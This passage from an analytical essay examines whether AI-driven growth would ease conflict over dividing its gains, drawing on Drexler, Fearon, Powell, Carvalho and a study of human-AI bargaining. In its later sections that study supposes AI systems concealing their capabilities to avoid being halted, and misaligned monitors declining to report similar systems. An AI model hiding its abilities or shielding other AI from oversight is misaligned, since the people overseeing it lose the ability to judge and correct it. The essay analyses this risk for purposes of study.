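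The result also depends on what A keeps if its attempt fails. The model assumes that A loses all of the growth, which may be right for a war between great powers. But a company that loses a lawsuit over its rivals' profits would probably keep most of its business. If A would still have 500 of the 2,000 units after a failed attempt, the threshold falls from 91% to 50%. If the loser always kept a quarter of the total, the threshold would be 50% however large the total was, so growth would not discourage the attempt.

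### One large step or many small ones

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), an essay with the same title as the talk, Drexler stresses that the parties must in effect face a single decision about the whole expansion. The world economy has typically grown by about 3.5% a year, and at that rate would take about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. Parties that plan only 12 years ahead would see growth of about 50%, which is the case in which a grab is worthwhile above 37%. Seventeen such expansions in a row would multiply the total by nearly 1,000, but parties that looked only one step ahead would have the same reason to fight each time.

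Drexler also admits a weakness in the logarithmic model, which treats a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year as equal to a rise from $100 million to $200 million. He thinks that someone who now has $100,000 a year would care far more about the first, and that parties should compare outcomes from where they stand today. This helps his case as long as the growth is still ahead. But someone who already has $100 million a year will judge the next doubling from there. Two parties with 1,000 units each and no further growth to come are again dividing a fixed total, and if either would lose half of what it has in a failed grab, they have as much reason to fight as they did with one unit each.

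Abundance would therefore discourage conflict most while the parties were still waiting for it, which is a reason to settle the division before anyone has the gains.

### Goals that have no limit

Drexler notes that some desires can be fully satisfied. Most people want only so much food, and few would have a use for 50 houses. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, objects that many value systems have no such limit. A hedonistic utilitarian, who thinks that only pleasure and suffering matter, would want to turn as much matter as possible into computers that run happy minds, and would still want more after getting a thousand galaxies.

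*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* distinguishes moral views by how the best achievable outcome improves as resources grow. Twice the resources can achieve twice as much good on a linear view and more than twice as much on a superlinear one. If A's utility were the square of its holdings, a grab for 2,000 units would be worth attempting whenever its chance of success was above 25%. Growth could therefore make conflict more attractive to a party with a superlinear view.

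Few people today have goals of this kind. But Forethought suggests that great wealth could make them more common, because people whose everyday wants are satisfied would turn to whichever desires are slowest to be satisfied. A billionaire who has all the houses she wants may start to care about how many planets are named after her. Reflection with the help of AI could also lead people to views that value every additional resource equally. If either happens, a model based on how people value money now would underestimate how much they will want later.

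A defender of Drexler can reply that even a party with linear utility should hesitate to fight. If A and B are equally strong, each has about a 50% chance of winning, so an equal share is roughly as good as a fight. If the fight would also destroy a tenth of the total, A would need about a 56% chance of winning to do as well by fighting as by sharing equally. This gives equal rivals a reason to share, but it does little to protect a much weaker party.

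The outcome may be lopsided even without a fight. Suppose that A's utility is linear, B's is logarithmic, and they divide the total by Nash's rule, which maximises the product of their gains. Each keeps its one unit if they fail to agree. With a total of three, B gets 1.45 units, or 48%. With a total of 2,000, B gets 298 units, or 15%. B is then so rich that further units mean little to it, but it still fears losing the whole deal as much as before, so it concedes more.

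B might be content with this, since it has 298 times what it started with. The result is harder to accept if the units are voting shares, because A would then also have 85% of the votes.

### People who compare their share with other people's

Drexler's model assumes that A cares only about what A has. If each party instead subtracts the other's utility from its own, so that only being ahead matters, an equal division of 2,000 units is no better for either party than an equal division of two. Provided that the winner of a grab leaves the loser with one unit, a party gains as much from success as it loses from failure, so the threshold is 50% whatever the total. Even partial envy undoes much of the effect of abundance. If each party subtracts only half of the other's utility, the threshold for a total of 2,000 units is 64%.

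Tomasik points out that middle-class people in rich countries, who lack very little, still quarrel, insult each other and get jealous, and that some people enjoy controlling others. Drexler agrees that the desire for status limits his argument. He answers that everyone could live very well even if large gaps in wealth continued. That is true, but it does not help someone who minds the gap itself. He also says it remains a problem that people value power over others, since control does not grow with total wealth.

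Drexler is more hopeful about security. People object to others' wealth partly because the wealthy can use it against them, and he believes new defensive technology could protect a weaker party even if resources were very unequal. He says this question needs much more investigation. His case depends heavily on the answer, because a country that fears attack has a reason to want more resources than its rival even if it has no other use for them.

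### Late gains and uncertain growth

People who lose from a new technology often lose before anyone gains much. Drexler expects deep disruption in any future with such powerful technology, and he does not try in his essay to solve the resulting problems.

In the logarithmic model, a long wait can still be worth it. A worker who spends ten years on half her income loses 0.69 units of utility each year, or 6.93 in total. One year at a thousand times her old income would add 6.91, almost making up the loss. If her income rose to only 50% above its old level, she would need about 17 years to make it up. A promise of future gains is therefore much more persuasive if the gains are enormous.

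A worker could understand Drexler's argument perfectly and still want payment now, because the calculation leaves out most of what would worry her. She cannot pay this year's rent with income from 2040, and she may die before it arrives. She would also need whoever holds the gains by then to give her a share, and she may no longer have a job, in which case she couldn't go on strike to demand one.

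Drexler's main worry is that people will not believe in the growth. In 2018 he complained that none of the technologies that physics and engineering made realistic seemed credible to decision-makers. Governments that expect ordinary growth will keep acting as if resources were scarce, for example by competing over the South China Sea.

But A's threshold can rise a lot even if A is not certain that the total will be large. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that the total will rise to 2,000 and a 90% chance that it will rise only to three, and must decide whether to share or try to seize it all before knowing which will happen. Its threshold is 60%, compared with 37% if it ruled out the larger figure. If it thinks the two are equally likely, the threshold is 84%, close to the 91% it would be if A were certain of the larger figure.

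Drexler proposes that researchers and unofficial diplomats draft agreements in advance, based on milder assumptions that officials can already take seriously, such as cheap solar power and widespread automation. Governments would then have something ready to adopt when events discredit the old policies. He wants these plans to be acceptable to the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor.

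### Who thinks that one person's gain is another's loss

Many people doubt that growth can benefit everyone, and economists have measured how common this belief is. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. They asked how strongly people agreed with four statements:

- If one ethnic group becomes richer, this generally comes at the expense of other groups.
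- If people without American citizenship do better economically, this generally comes at the expense of citizens.
- If one country makes more money from international trade, the other country generally makes less.
- If one income class becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of others.

People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.51. People were most likely to agree with the statement about income classes.

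The survey measures a belief about where wealth comes from. Someone can reject all four statements and still know that a company cannot pay the same dollar to both its shareholders and its staff. But someone who agrees with the statements is likely to see a fortune made in AI as a loss to everyone else, and will probably not be reassured to hear that total wealth is growing.

People with more zero-sum beliefs gave more support to redistribution from rich to poor. Among those with household incomes under $25,000, support was 0.13 higher at the top of the zero-sum index than at the bottom, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Among those with incomes over $100,000, it was 0.20 higher. Self-interest cannot explain the link in the richer group, which would pay for the redistribution. Part of the link arises because the index and the redistribution questions both ask about income. When Chinoy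 and colleagues dropped the statement about income classes from the index, the differences fell to 0.04 and 0.12.

They suggest two moral reasons for the link. People who think the rich gained at the expense of the poor may see a tax as compensation for harm, and they may also think that money made this way is undeserved. People with these beliefs also tended to support tighter limits on immigration. The beliefs help explain disagreements within parties, since zero-sum Democrats were more likely than other Democrats to want less immigration, and zero-sum Republicans were more likely than other Republicans to support redistribution.

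These beliefs seem to come partly from experience, including that of earlier generations. People whose families had risen in the income ranking since their great-grandparents' time were less zero-sum in their thinking, but those whose families had fallen were not clearly more zero-sum. Immigrants' zero-sum scores averaged 0.47, compared with 0.52 for people with no immigrant parents or grandparents. Black respondents had the highest average of any racial group, at 0.58, and those who knew of enslaved ancestors scored a little higher than those who did not. Slavery enriched some people at the expense of others, so families that pass on a zero-sum view because of it are not simply mistaken about economics.

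Chinoy and colleagues also used the World Values Survey to test whether growth changes such beliefs. In the survey, people in many countries say whether they think people can only get rich at the expense of others or wealth can grow so there is enough for everyone. Those who had lived through faster growth in their first 20 years were less zero-sum, even after the researchers adjusted for age, year of birth and country. But growth five percentage points a year faster, enough to make a country about two and a half times as rich after 20 years, went with a zero-sum score only 0.02 lower on a 0-to-1 scale. Growing a thousandfold in 20 years would take a rate of about 41% a year, and nothing in the data comes close.

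These findings are all correlations, but they suggest a complication for Drexler's argument. People who come to believe that wealth can grow for everyone may fight less over their share but also become less willing to support redistribution. Belief in abundance could then calm the dispute while leaving the division more unequal.

### Whether growth has softened conflict before

The economist Benjamin Friedman (2005), in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, argues that growth has made societies more generous. He imagines the average citizen comparing her life with how she lived 20 years ago, or with how her parents lived. A society becomes more tolerant, more democratic and more willing to help the poor when most people feel they are getting ahead, and less so when most feel stuck. If he is right that people judge their lives mainly against their own past, the objection from envy is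 much weaker.

Much of his evidence comes from American attitudes to immigrants. Hostility was strong in the 1880s and 1890s, when, he says, most citizens were stagnating or falling behind. After 1900 it gave way to a policy of welcoming immigrants and turning them into Americans, which helped create the public high school. Congress passed strict quotas that discriminated by country of origin in the 1920s, which he considers another bad period for most people, and abolished them in the 1960s. Anti-immigrant feeling grew again in the 1980s and faded in the late 1990s.

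Friedman admits that the Great Depression does not fit his theory. Everyone knew they were not getting ahead, but the country became more generous and strengthened its democratic institutions. This is a serious exception, because the Depression was the harshest economic test in the period he studied, and he has only a handful of American episodes supporting his theory. An audience member at the Carnegie Council raised another exception, the Indian state of Gujarat, where incomes rose quickly while hostility to Muslims was intense. The questioner blamed the hostility partly on inequality that growth had produced. Friedman replied that economics is never the only influence, which is reasonable but makes his theory harder to test.

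Reviewers of *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* were divided. A review in the *Journal of Markets & Morality* (2006) found considerable evidence in the book, but not all of it convincing. Wilkinson admired its scholarship but thought its theory fragile. The economist Joseph Stiglitz welcomed the book in *The Ethical Economist* (2005), but said that growth raises people's aspirations along with their incomes. He thought that choosing how to spend money was no easier for the United States than for poor countries, although the consequences were far more painful for poor countries.

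Stiglitz also argued that the kind of growth matters more than the amount, because policies that raise output can either reduce poverty or increase it. American output per person had been growing while median household income was falling. Friedman largely agrees, since by growth he means rising living standards for most of the population, and he counted the United States of 2005 as a country at risk.

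Some conflicts have also lasted through centuries of growth. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* observes that inequality, conflict and subjugation have continued despite a huge rise in incomes, and that many past wrongs came from people's moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources. Drexler thinks competition for land shaped war from the beginning, but he concedes that religion, ethnic hatred and old grievances would still cause conflict without it.

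Friedman's theory supports Drexler's argument only if living standards keep improving and most people share in the gains. A single enormous rise in income might soften conflict for the generation that lived through it but do little for their children, who would have grown up rich and seen no progress. And if a few companies kept nearly everything that AI produced, the average citizen would have no reason to feel that she was getting ahead, however fast total output grew.

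## The case that the real contest is over control

Growth can make every party richer, but one party can gain power over another only if the other loses power, however rich both become. Some people therefore think the dispute over advanced AI is mainly about control, and that whoever has control will eventually decide who gets the money too. Suppose a law gives citizens 30% of AI profits. If the people who direct the AI systems later become powerful enough to change that law, the citizens will get their 30% only as long as those people are willing to pay it.

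### Goods that growth cannot supply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he tried to explain why people in rich countries still care so much about distribution. He contrasted the material economy, in which technology keeps raising output, with a positional economy of things that stay scarce however productive a society becomes. His examples include old master paintings, beautiful landscapes, status symbols and leadership jobs. Hirsch never gave a short definition, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reads him as meaning scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

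Access to these goods depends on rank. If 20 people apply for three leadership jobs, the three with the best qualifications get them. If all 20 first spend another two years at university, there are still only three jobs, and everyone has lost two years. Hirsch called such competition zero-sum. Tyssedal thinks this is only roughly right, because the supply of some positional goods can grow a little and because the contest is often so wasteful that the competitors lose overall. Two AI companies that each spend an extra $10 billion on computers to overtake the other may also end up level, although the computers would do some useful work.

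Control over other people fits Hirsch's description closely, since only one group at a time can hold a majority of a company's votes. But some kinds of power can grow for everyone. If two countries both get better vaccines, each can do more than before and neither loses anything. Advanced AI would provide both kinds of power, often through the same system, because a model that helps design vaccines may also help design weapons.

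### Agreeing to cooperate but not on the terms

Countries can agree that they need common rules and still fight over what the rules should be. The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied such disputes in *Global Communications and National Power*, which covers radio broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing. If two countries broadcast on the same frequency, they drown each other out, so both gain from almost any rule that puts them on different frequencies. Before the 1970s, governments mainly wanted to avoid interference and allocated the spectrum with little conflict. Later they disagreed about who should get which part.

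Krasner argues that these later disputes were about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. Clever design could not settle that choice, and he finds that it depended mainly on the states' relative bargaining power. New technologies caused new disputes by changing who had power. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was very unequal and governments disagreed about basic principles, they never agreed on common rules, and the stronger states did as they pleased.

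An agreement to limit AI could raise the same difficulty. Suppose the leading country has 100 units of computing power, its rival has 60, and both fear an accident with a more powerful system. They could freeze computing power at present levels, which would preserve the leader's advantage, or cap both countries at 60, which would remove it. Both countries might prefer either limit to none, but they would disagree about which to adopt.

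Krasner's evidence comes from a single field. He writes that all parties would have been worse off without common rules, and he finds that countries created such rules where power was more evenly balanced. His argument therefore counts more against the hope that fairness will decide the terms than against the hope that countries will cooperate at all.

### What each side could get by fighting

A fight usually costs both sides something, so they could both do better by agreeing on a division that reflects their chances of winning. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) makes this precise with a model in which two states, A and B, are dividing a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and fighting costs A an amount *cA* and B an amount *cB*. Fighting is then worth *p* − *cA* to A and 1 − *p* − *cB* to B.

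If each side values every unit equally, A prefers a peaceful share *x* to fighting whenever *x* is greater than *p* − *cA*. B gets the remaining 1 − *x* and prefers this to fighting whenever *x* is less than *p* + *cB*. Both sides therefore do better by settling on any share for A between *p* − *cA* and *p* + *cB* than by fighting. If each side has an even chance of winning and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, A's share can be anything between 0.4 and 0.6.

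A can gain from greater power without using it. If its chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9, and B has to accept a share it could have refused before. But power does not determine the exact split. When the range is 0.4 to 0.6, a fifth of the prize is still open, and the parties might settle on 0.5 because both think an equal split is fair.

The range depends on how much damage a fight would do relative to the value of the prize. If the prize becomes ten times as valuable and a fight does no more damage than before, the damage to each side falls from 0.1 to 0.01 of the prize, and the range shrinks to between 0.49 and 0.51. So if a fight would leave the new wealth intact and the parties still value every unit equally, growth reduces the damage relative to the prize, which is the opposite of the effect Drexler hopes for.

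### Why a deal that both sides want can fail

One reason is that each side knows things about itself that the other does not. If A and B both think they have an 80% chance of winning, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, each will demand at least 0.7, which they cannot both have. Two rational sides could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but Fearon points out that each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians underestimated Japan's army. The Japanese could not correct this by announcing that their army was good, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and revealing their plans would have made winning harder. An AI company that wanted to prove how capable its unreleased model was could face a similar choice between being disbelieved and giving away its methods.

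Private information cannot explain every fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that the two sides in a long civil war usually get to know each other's abilities well but keep fighting. Britain went to war in 1939 after growing more certain of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

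The prize may also be hard to divide. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and perhaps only one group can direct the most powerful AI system. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes often explain wars, because the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently avoided a war between families by using lotteries to allocate building contracts.

Powell shows that a lottery would always be better than fighting over an indivisible prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1, each side has an even chance of winning it, and each loses 0.1 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each side, while a coin toss is worth 0.5. But the loser of the toss could still choose to fight. Powell therefore treats indivisible prizes as a case of the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one of them will later be able and willing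 to break it.

### When one side is getting stronger

The commitment problem is most serious when power is shifting quickly. Suppose A and B have a stake worth 1 to divide today and another worth 3 to divide later. If they fight today, the winner takes both. A has a 50% chance of winning now but will have a 90% chance later, and a fight at either time reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

Fighting today gives B a 50% chance of winning 4 units, minus 0.1 lost in fighting, so it is worth 1.9. If B keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole first stake today, which is worth 1. A could later fight for the second stake, worth 3, with a 90% chance of winning, which would give A 2.7 − 0.1 = 2.6. A will not accept less than that, so B can expect at most 0.4 from the second stake. B therefore fights, because peace is worth at most 1.4 to it, compared with 1.9 from fighting.

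| Outcome | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight today | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Best peace for B that A would keep to later | 2.6 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| B takes today's stake and A promises it 1 unit later | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Both sides would prefer the last outcome to fighting. A would promise it today, but when the time came, it could get 2.6 by fighting and would have no reason to settle for 2. B knows this, so it does not believe the promise. Neither side has lied or misjudged the other's strength. A declining state in this position fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. Fearon stresses that it may have no fear of a later attack.

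Powell shows that bargaining breaks down in this way if the shift in power is larger than the surplus from peace. In the example, the amount A can guarantee itself rises by 0.7, from 1.9 to 2.6, while peace saves only 0.2. If A's later chance of winning were 70% instead of 90%, B could get up to 2 units from peace, so it would not fight. B would also keep the peace if a fight did more than 0.35 units of damage to each side, so very destructive weapons can prevent this kind of war.

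A larger future prize can cause the fight. If the later stake were worth 1 instead of 3, B would get 0.9 from fighting and as much as 1.2 from peace. B prefers to fight once the later stake exceeds 1.75. Expecting great wealth from AI could therefore give a declining party a reason to act before the wealth arrives.

This result depends on how B values each further unit. Suppose B has one unit that nobody can take by force, though fighting would use up some of it, and measures utility by the logarithm of what it holds, as Drexler does. Fighting today would leave B with either 4.9 or 0.9 units, for an average utility of 0.74. Peace would leave it with up to 2.4 units, for a utility of up to 0.88. B would then choose peace, even though it would end up with the smaller share and less power. A party that cares about power for its own sake would be harder to satisfy.

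The historical evidence is mixed. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia could not credibly promise to show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon doubts that this fear alone was enough to cause the war. He later added, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements. Any theory that blames these conflicts on the parties' inability to make credible promises also has to explain why they were eventually able to make them.

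### States, companies and workers

The same calculation could apply to a country that expects a rival's lead in AI to become decisive. It might block the rival's supply of chips, sabotage its data centres or start a war while it still has a good chance of winning. A concession could make matters worse by shifting power further. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because the Finns thought he would use them to demand more. A country that gives a rival access to its best AI system may face the same danger, because the system could help the rival build a better one.

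This argument for war is much weaker if a country doubts that its rival's lead will be decisive, or thinks it can copy the rival's methods within a year. War between nuclear-armed states would also do them far more harm than it would take for B to prefer peace in the example. Such states may be more likely to try sabotage or trade restrictions, which are less harmful than war.

Dependence can shift power between friendly countries too. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, describes a scenario in which AI becomes essential to most production and a few firms in the United States and China supply it. American suppliers could then cause the equivalent of a national strike in another country by withdrawing their systems. Poorer countries might have little to bargain with apart from resources such as rare minerals. Carvalho says this scenario is deliberately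 extreme and may be unlikely.

Companies could gain power over their customers in a similar way. Suppose a hospital group spends $100 million a year on administration, and an AI supplier offers to do the work for $60 million. The group accepts and dismisses its staff, whom it would cost a further $20 million to rehire. Going back would therefore cost $120 million in the first year, so the supplier could raise its price to almost that amount, which is more than the group paid before AI. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and Carvalho expects it to be most serious where a few suppliers act together. A long contract or a second supplier would protect the hospital group.

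A government that relied on one company's systems for its tax office and its army would be in a weaker position than the hospital group, because it could not safely stop using them for even a week. It might therefore want to take control of the company while it could still manage without those systems. But the government may also be the side gaining power. Carvalho expects governments to finance leading AI companies, protect their secrets and limit competition between them, until the boundary between the companies and the security services disappears. A founder who accepted a government stake in return for a promise of independence would then have little power to enforce it.

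For workers, the equivalent of fighting is a strike. A union that expects AI to take over its members' jobs in five years can still stop production today, so its position resembles B's. The workers have reason to doubt any company promise of generous payments after the jobs are gone, because by then a strike would cost the company nothing. Striking for higher wages this year would not solve this problem, so the union would need to win something lasting, such as shares, a legally protected fund or seats on the board.

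### When the strong no longer need the weak

Carvalho extends the workers' problem to democracy. He argues that European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because strikes and riots threatened them and disrupted industrial production. They also had an interest in educating the workers they needed. If AI and robots did nearly all the work, including policing and fighting, these reasons would disappear, and elites would have no incentive to support a basic income for everyone else.

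This part of Carvalho's scenario does not depend on a few companies dominating the market. He accepts that cheap AI would reduce the power of the companies that build the models. He wrote soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model, which he took as evidence that every country might be able to run its own. But cheap systems would, if anything, make workers easier to replace. His account of elites leaves out some motives. Many rich people vote for higher taxes or give money away without any threat of a strike, and people in democracies may defend their institutions because they consider them just.

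*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) formally models what happens when a strong party stops needing a weak one. The parties are humans and AI systems that act as if they had goals of their own. They divide one unit of resources, all of which humans had before AI. AI makes resources more productive, so humans can be as well off as before with less. If it makes resources in human hands five times as productive, humans need a 20% share.

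If the AI places no value on human welfare, it will give up at most the fraction of its output that human cooperation adds. If it could produce 70% as much without humans, their cooperation adds 30%, and a deal that gives them their 20% is possible. If it could produce 90% as much without them, their cooperation adds only 10%, and no such deal is possible. The AI's total capability does not affect this result, because greater capability raises its output with and without humans in the same proportion.

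Even when the AI needs people, they may end up worse off than before. Mohseni points out that conflict or competition for land and energy can push their disagreement payoff, which is what they would get if bargaining broke down, far below their old standard of living. If the AI had nearly all the bargaining power, it would give humans only enough to keep them working, or their disagreement payoff if that was higher. Suppose a 10% share kept them working, and a breakdown would leave them with half their former welfare. On the model's scale, their welfare would fall from 0.63 before AI to 0.39.

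Humans can also have leverage through the damage they could do. If an AI did not need humans at all, they could secure their 20% only if they could destroy more than 20% of what it would otherwise produce. As the AI became more capable, the same amount of damage would be a smaller fraction of its output, just as the losses from fighting are smaller relative to a larger prize in Fearon's model.

Without either kind of leverage, humans depend on the AI's alignment, which the model represents as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI places on human welfare. With a required share of 20%, this weight must be at least 0.24 if the AI's capability is 1, 0.76 if it is 10 and 0.97 if it is 100. These figures depend on the units of measurement, as Mohseni notes, but with the share held at 20%, the required weight approaches 1 as capability grows, whatever the units.

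Several of the model's conclusions rest on assumptions about the future. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will depend less on humans, have more bargaining power and be harder for humans to damage. But people might keep finding new tasks that AI needs them to do. The conclusion that alignment must be nearly perfect also assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that its use for more resources keeps growing relative to what those resources are worth to humans. If human productivity rose as fast as the AI's capability, weaker alignment would be enough. And if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking what people had, people would lose nothing when bargaining failed.

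The model also applies to people. If AI stays an obedient tool, Mohseni treats the people who control it as the stronger party, and alignment then means how much they care about everyone else. This is close to Carvalho's scenario, but its conditions are clearer. A small group of owners would have to need almost nothing from other people, be safe from anything those people could do, and care little about them. Owners who still needed customers, feared elections or had ordinary sympathy for others would not meet these conditions.

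### Whether people can divide control

A natural reply is that people could divide control of AI, as they already divide power within companies and governments. This could reduce the power any one party has over the rest, though it would not give everyone more power over everyone else. Fearon's theory gives this reply some support. A rising state can avoid an attack by transferring some of the sources of its new strength, and in the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

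The simplest way to divide control is to give each party a veto. Suppose, in the example with two stakes, that A and B can use the later stake of 3 only if both agree. If a court can enforce this rule, neither gets anything from the stake without the other, so Nash's rule would give each 1.5. B would then have no reason to fight today. But if A can defy the court and seize the stake, it can still get 2.6, and B is back to 0.4. A veto therefore works much better between shareholders in one country than between rival states. It also favours whoever is content with things as they are, and either party can use it to block the release of a new medicine, for example, to get a concession on something else.

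A voting trust separates money from control. Shareholders transfer their votes to trustees and keep their dividends. The founders of an AI company could therefore keep most of the profits while trustees decided which systems to release. Trustees who answered to several groups would be harder for any one group to capture. The parties would still have to agree on who appoints the trustees, who can dismiss them and when the trust ends, since founders who could dissolve it after five years could then take back control. The public commission in the Sanders bill would face the same questions.

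Licensing lets a government stop a company without owning any of it. The company has a strong reason to obey as long as losing its licence would hurt the company more than it would hurt the government. If hospitals and the army relied on that company alone, the government might not dare to withdraw the licence. To keep the threat of withdrawal credible, the government would need to keep a second supplier or the ability to work without AI. Licensing does little against a foreign state, or against a domestic government that abuses the systems itself.

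Inspection deals with private information. If B's inspectors can see how strong A's systems are, the two sides are less likely to overestimate their chances and fight as a result. But inspection does not solve the commitment problem, because in the example B fights even though it knows exactly how strong A will become. Inspectors can help only if they warn B while it can still act.

Punishing capability gives AI systems and companies a reason to hide it. In Mohseni's model, if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-aligned system of that kind does better by hiding its ability whenever hiding is easy enough. A company that expected to lose its licence for building too powerful a system would have a similar incentive. Mohseni also recommends choosing monitors from outside the group of AI systems they watch, since misaligned monitors would not report others like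 themselves. The same reasoning supports having companies inspected by people who do not hope to work for them later.

Shared facilities come closest to addressing the shift in power itself. Suppose countries A and B agree to run their most powerful systems in one place, where both have equal access and neither can start a large project without the other's consent. If this kept A's later chance of winning below about 73%, B would no longer gain by fighting today. But the host country could seize the building, and either country could build a second facility in secret. The partners could reduce the risk of seizure by keeping essential parts of the system in each country, so that neither could run it alone.

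How well sharing works also depends on how finely the parties can divide the source of power. Fearon finds that bargaining over strategic territory leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer makes a large difference to a state's chances. Two countries can divide computing time by the hour and stop if one breaks the agreement. They cannot divide a finished model this way, because a country that has copied it can keep using it. An agreement to share computing time would therefore be easier to enforce step by step than one to share models.

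All these arrangements work better for parties that can withhold something. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, competition between them leaves each group with only what it would get without an agreement. Suppose one country makes the best chips and another makes the only machines that can produce them. Each can refuse to cooperate, so they have good reason to share control. A third country that supplies easily replaceable labour has much less to bargain with. The two leading countries could divide control fairly between themselves and still leave the third with nothing. Their own citizens could use elections to demand a share of the gains, but people in the third country would have to rely mainly on persuading the leading countries that sharing with them was fair.

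## Whether people come to agree on fair shares: the experiments

How far people can win a share of AI's gains by persuasion depends partly on how often they agree about what is fair. Researchers have studied such agreement for decades by having volunteers divide real money. Volunteers usually agree on a rule when they do not know which share will be theirs, but they disagree much more when they have earned some of the money or taken a side.

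### Choosing a rule before knowing one's income

Rawls and Harsanyi reached different conclusions about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, but both relied on argument alone. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, reported on experiments with 98 groups of students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. The students, usually five to a group, first studied four rules for choosing between distributions of income:

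- Choose the distribution that gives the poorest class the most. This is a simple version of Rawls's difference principle.
- Choose the distribution with the highest average, as Harsanyi would if people valued every dollar equally.
- Choose the highest average that still gives everyone a minimum income, or floor. The group sets the floor.
- Choose the highest average that keeps the gap between richest and poorest within a limit. The group sets the limit.

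They practised on made-up household incomes. One practice problem had four distributions, each with five income classes. The averages below assume the classes are the same size.

| Distribution | Richest class | Poorest class | Average | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 | Highest average |
| 2 | $28,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 | Gap of at most $15,000 |
| 3 | $31,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 | Floor of $14,000 |
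| 4 | $21,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 | Most for the poorest |

Each group then discussed the rules for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. If everyone agreed on a rule, the researchers used it to select a distribution, and in most of the experiments each student drew an income class at random. If the group did not agree, the researchers picked a distribution at random.

Of the 83 groups that needed a unanimous vote, 76 reached one. The seven that failed were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters called a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first deadlock. Among the 81 groups that chose a rule, 78% chose a floor, ten chose the highest average, and one chose the difference principle.

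These results are good evidence that people can reach a reasoned agreement when they judge impartially. They offer less support for the answers philosophers worked out in advance, since most groups rejected both Rawls's rule and Harsanyi's. Discussion may also have contributed less to the agreement than it seems, because students already ranked the floor rule highest on average before they started talking.

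The groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. In the practice problem, raising the floor from $12,000 to $15,000 changes the choice from distribution 1 to distribution 4, which the difference principle also selects. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, and about $19,700 in Warsaw. Groups at the same university also differed, with a standard deviation of about $3,900 in Maryland. In one discussion, a student said that a civilised society should be able to support at least 10% of its people and another suggested 2%, though both could have voted for a floor.

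No student could gain by holding out, because nobody knew who would do well if the group failed to agree. Suppose instead that one student already had the $32,000 place in distribution 1 and could keep it by refusing to sign. A floor of $14,000 would cost her $1,000, and the difference principle would cost her $11,000. She might accept either rule because she thought it fair, but these experiments do not measure how often people would do that. The founders and shareholders of an AI company are in her position, since they already know what they own.

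### When losing costs more

Rawls thought people would protect the worst-off because their choice would bind them for life. In these experiments, the worst outcome was going home with a few dollars less. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the stakes feel larger by crediting some groups with $40 per person and asking them how to share out deductions from it, but this did not change the amounts the students could earn.

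Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, made it worse to end up with the smaller share. Each volunteer chose from a list of divisions between two players without knowing which player they would be. The first option gave 240 units to Player 1 and nothing to Player 2. Each further option took 20 units from Player 1 but gave only 10 to Player 2, until the ninth gave both players 80. The difference principle selects this equal option. In an earlier experiment with the same list, only 13.7% of people followed that principle.

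Teng and colleagues added a second stage, in which volunteers earned 30 units each time they moved a slider on a screen to exactly the middle. In one version, anyone who had received less than 75 units in the first stage had to do this without a numerical scale, which made it harder. The equal option was the only one that gave both players the scale. Compared with the first option, it cost a volunteer 40 units on average but removed a 50% chance of working without the scale. Choosing it therefore raised her expected earnings if the scale helped her complete at least three more sliders.

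Under these conditions, most volunteers chose the equal option. Over a third still followed the difference principle when the researchers made losing less damaging. People seem more willing to protect the worst-off when the worst position means losing something they need to earn money. This gives Rawls some support. It is also a reason to make agreements about AI early, while many people still do not know whether they will keep their jobs. But the equal option was good insurance as well as a fair division, and someone who knows her job is safe does not need insurance.

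### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, applied the veil to AI directly. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies in which participants played a tree-harvesting game. Each participant got one of four fields, some with many trees and some with few, and an AI assistant helped with the harvest. Participants decided whether the assistant should collect as many trees as possible, by working in the rich fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Some chose before learning which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

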